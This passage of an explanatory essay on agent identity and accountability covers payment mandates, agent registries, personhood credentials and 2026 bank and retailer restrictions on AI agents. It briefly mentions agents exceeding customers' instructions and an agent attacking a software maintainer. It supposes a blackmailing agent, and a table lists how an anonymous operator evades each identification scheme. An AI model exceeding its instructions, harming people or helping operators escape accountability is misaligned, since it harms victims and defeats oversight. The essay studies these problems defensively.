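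4. The agent completes a "closed" version of each mandate and signs it. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, which ties them to those headphones at that price.
5. The company that holds the customer's payment details compares the closed Payment Mandate with the conditions and releases the details needed for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate in the same way, and its payment processor collects the $110.
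7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the customer stays to watch, they can approve the $110 checkout directly, and the open mandates are unnecessary.

### What the shop can prove in a dispute

If the customer later denies ordering the headphones, the shop can produce its signed checkout, both versions of the Checkout Mandate and its receipt. Anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that the customer's key was used to approve the conditions, that the agent named in them accepted this exact checkout, and that $110 is within the limit. If the shop had accepted the mandate for a $130 pair, the same records would count against it, because the protocol requires the shop to check the conditions.

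In a dispute, the shop has only part of the information, because the agent, the card network and the companies that handled the payment hold the payment records. The shop therefore needs the cooperation of at least one of them. The specification leaves open how long they should keep these records, how the shop can get them, and who decides the dispute.

The mandates also cannot prove that the parcel arrived, that the customer signed rather than someone who had picked up their phone, or that the agent chose well. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that books a $5,000 family holiday on the wrong weekend, with nonrefundable flights and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorised every payment and every seller delivered, but no rule clearly settles who should bear the loss.

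Wagman, who founded an AI company, would put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that had not adopted chip cards bear certain fraud losses, which encouraged them to upgrade. Wagman also wants mandates to include the customer's priorities, such as not making nonrefundable bookings without asking first. AP2 allows this because developers can add new types of condition, but each one needs an exact procedure for checking it, which would be easy to write for "refundable" but not for "a hotel the children will like".

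Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards (Nawrocki, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, 30 April 2026). The alliance's payments working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as the starting point for a common specification. Verifiable Intent is a log of the agent actions that a user has authorised, according to PPC Land. A second FIDO group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how people delegate tasks to agents.

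Few shops could have relied on any of this by mid-2026. Lumar (2026), which assesses how ready websites are for agents, classed AP2 as in early pilots on 28 July and knew of no verified production use by outside companies.

### Registration in return for limited liability

Delegations and mandates connect an agent to a person who already exists in law. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes that registering an agent should create something new in law, as registering a company does. The scheme has three levels:

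- **Basic** registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can refer to it.
- **Standard** registration gives it a defined legal status and gives the people behind it some legal protection.
- **Full** registration also requires a surety bond, which is money set aside for claims, and a contract that both people and programs can read and that covers how to resolve disputes.

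The scheme appeals to owners mainly because it limits their liability. They can lose what they have put into the agent, but not their house or savings. If an owner abuses the arrangement, a court can remove this protection and let victims claim against the owner personally, which company law calls piercing the veil. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to price an agent's risks, and thinks the scheme could then sustain itself without a government mandate.

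Suppose an agent causes $100,000 of damage. A registered owner with a $20,000 bond and no other assets in the business loses $20,000. An unregistered owner might have to pay the full amount, but only if somebody finds them. If the chance of that is p, their expected loss is p × $100,000, so registration is cheaper only if p is above 20%. It suits a company with an office and a reputation to protect, but offers nothing to someone who is confident of staying hidden. The registered owner's victims are also left $80,000 short unless the owner has insurance or loses the liability protection.

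The proposed Delaware trial of "artificial intelligence companies" would similarly protect owners only inside the trial and only if they follow its rules. Consumer and criminal law would still apply in full (Fortune, 2026). Argentina's Congress is also considering a bill on companies that people own and agents run (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026).

### Proving that a person exists without naming them

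A website whose main problem is large numbers of fake accounts may not need to know its users' names. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. A trusted issuer, such as a tax office, gives each eligible person at most one. The design depends on a check in the physical world, where an AI cannot pass as a human, and on cryptography that an AI cannot forge.

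When the holder visits a website, their device produces a zero-knowledge proof that they have a valid credential. The website assigns them a pseudonym that works only there. The issuer cannot track what the holder does, and websites cannot link the holder's pseudonyms even if they pool their records. But a holder who returns to a website gets the same pseudonym, so the site can ban them or limit how many accounts they open.

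A person could use the credential to vouch for an agent, and the website could limit how many agents each person registers. With a limit of five, the roughly 17,000 people behind Moltbook's 1.5 million agents could have registered at most 85,000.

The credential does not give a victim anyone to sue, because its purpose is to hide the holder's name. It also does not reliably limit each person to one credential. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so one person might collect a credential from each. People might also sell theirs.

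Hadfield and colleagues describe a compromise from a workshop in August 2026, attended by 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and standards and regulatory bodies. The agent's owner registers with an independent registry, which gives the agent pseudonymous identifiers. A seller can ignore them, check that one is valid, or ask for more information, such as what the agent has permission to do. A neutral third party could keep the owner's name and release it only through a legal process after the agent has caused harm. This would give the injured party someone to sue, which a personhood credential does not. It would also create a database that connects people with what they do online, which Adler and colleagues set out to avoid.

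### What banks and shops did in 2026

Companies were already turning agents away before any of these systems was in general use. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and book travel. *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse off its site, and blocked it when Meta refused. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself as an AI when it browses, while Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details and that the user approves every transaction (Daodu, 2026, *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*). Amazon cannot check these safeguards, because they are inside Muse.

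A mandate might solve that problem, but Amazon might still block Muse. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, sees the block as part of a fight over who controls the customer relationship. Advertising pays for much of the web, and JOLT Digest notes that it has little effect on agents. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to keep out a rival's agent, however well the agent identifies itself.

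In October, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". The policy is mainly about how agents gain access. A spokesperson told Hong (*You don't want rogue agents*, 2026) that the bank blocks agents that log in with customers' passwords but supports data sharing that customers authorise through approved services. It may therefore refuse an agent even when it knows both the customer and the company that made the agent. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi also restrict agents, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026).

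It is unclear how much harm prompted JPMorgan to block some services that AI agents use to move money. Axios reported that some agents had gone beyond their customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

Other companies allow agents under strict conditions. In August the German company Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot withdraw money. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, also requires a person to approve each purchase.

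Several groups are working on ways for agents to identify themselves. Meta and the customer-service company Sierra are developing a protocol, nicknamed Poppy, that lets a business know when an agent is acting for one of its customers. The company Proof has released x401, which lets a website require that someone with a verified government ID and a biometric signature take responsibility for an agent.

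Government has done less. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026. The bill would require agents acting for consumers to have documented, limited and revocable permission and to keep records of their actions. Under the same bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would pick out technical standards that agents and platforms could use to authenticate each other. Hadfield (2026) similarly argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that lawmakers should build registration and identification systems for agents as well as decide what agents may do.

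### An operator who does not want to be found

Suppose someone uses an agent to blackmail people, running it on their own computer with an open model and a crypto wallet that the agent created. None of the proposals alone would tie the agent to this person.

| Proposal | How the operator avoids it | What might still expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Runs the agent without a deployer, so nobody issues an ID | A service that requires an ID |
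| Authenticated delegation | Signs nothing, or uses an account in a false name | The identity provider's records of that account |
| AP2 mandate | Pays in crypto to sellers that do not ask for one | A purchase from a seller that does ask |
| Werbach's register | Never registers | A bank or host that accepts only registered agents |
| Personhood credential | Goes without, or rents a stranger's | Nothing, since the credential hides its holder |
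| Pseudonymous ID from a registry | Pays someone else to register | That person, under questioning |

Every identity system is vulnerable to people lending their IDs to others. Chan and colleagues compare this to adults buying alcohol for minors. People might hesitate to lend an ID if the borrower's behaviour would damage their own reputation, but a large enough payment could persuade them.

One method doesn't need the operator's cooperation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a canary, a distinctive piece of text, where the suspect agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent's model then searches its records for the canary and finds the customer's account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. A second type carries its signal in the meaning of the text, so it survives paraphrasing. An operator who filters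 out this type also makes the agent worse at its task.

This method might have worked on MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer. Its operator switched between several companies' models, but it would have been enough for one company to see one canary. The method fails against the blackmailer, whose open model runs at home and sends nothing to a model company. Even a successful search finds only an account, which may be under a false name.

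Hadfield and colleagues suggest another measure, training models not to deal in cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to. This might stop an agent that starts collecting money on its own initiative, but it would not stop the blackmailer, who would give the instruction.

### Why enforcement depends on refusal

The proposals that rely on registration can all prove that a link to a person exists, but none can force a reluctant operator to create one. The businesses an agent needs have to apply that pressure by turning away or restricting agents without a link. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to ask for IDs before large transactions. Hadfield and colleagues would also ask for more information before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or orders biological materials.

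Refusal works best where an agent has few alternatives. There are only a few large issuers of dollar stablecoins, but many companies rent out servers, and an agent needs only one of them to accept it. If each of 100 hosts independently had a 95% chance of refusing the blackmailer's agent, the chance of all 100 refusing would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

A business also has to recognize that its visitor is an agent. A rule against unidentified agents misses any that claim to be people, and the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs are no longer reliable. To enforce the rule properly, a website would have to ask every visitor for proof, which would make the rule an identity check for people as well.

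Such checks create records that hackers can steal and governments can demand. An agent's ID can also work like a cookie, the small file that lets advertisers track people across websites. A personal agent that runs for years would leave a detailed history of its owner's interests, and advertisers or political campaigns could then try to influence the agent itself.

The checks would also exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. People who run their own agents have no deployer to issue an ID, so they might have to rent one from a large company or lose access. Chan and colleagues hope for a free automatic service, like the one that issues security certificates to websites, but have not designed it. They also warn that services might rank users by how risky they seem and unfairly reject some groups. People without government identity papers would fail a check like Proof's.

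Finally, refusing agents without an accepted ID gives power to whoever decides which IDs count. Amazon can exclude a competitor and cite security as the reason. Visa and Mastercard chair the group writing the standard for agent payments, and Google and OpenAI help to lead the group working on delegation. These companies know the subject well, and their involvement makes shops more likely to adopt the resulting standards. But a new agent company would have to meet rules that its largest rivals helped to write.

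### The case for leaving anonymous agents lawful

Hadfield and colleagues point out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent that buys a weather forecast for a tenth of a cent is much like a cash customer. The seller has the money and doesn't need a name, and checking one would probably cost more than the forecast.

Anonymity also protects people whose governments would punish them for speaking. Adler and colleagues call anonymity one of the internet's founding principles. An agent could help such a person store a censored letter on a blockchain or send a donation to a country at war, but the government could use a register of agents and their owners to find and arrest that person. Whistleblowers face a similar danger from employers.

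A ban would also do little to stop criminals, who would not register their agents. Hadfield and colleagues warn that very strict limits on access to ordinary payments could push agents towards cryptocurrency. Law-abiding developers would bear most of the burden, and the authorities might see less of what other developers were doing.

The comparison with cash is weak because a person can spend only so much cash in a day, while one operator can run thousands of agents. If the law required an ID only for payments above $1,000, an operator could move $100,000 by having 200 agents send $500 each. A limit per personhood credential would make this harder without revealing anyone's name, as long as few people sold their credentials.

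Even if anonymous agents remain lawful, businesses can refuse them. Chan and colleagues recommend that services keep admitting agents without IDs but limit how fast they act, especially in financial transactions. That seems right for small purchases and reading public websites, where a slow agent can do little damage. It is less convincing for opening bank accounts or renting large numbers of AI chips, where a single approval can cause serious harm.

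Some victims would get no compensation under this compromise. Publishing a blog post would probably not require an ID, so someone in Shambaugh's position would still have to hope that the operator came forward or that the host took the post down.
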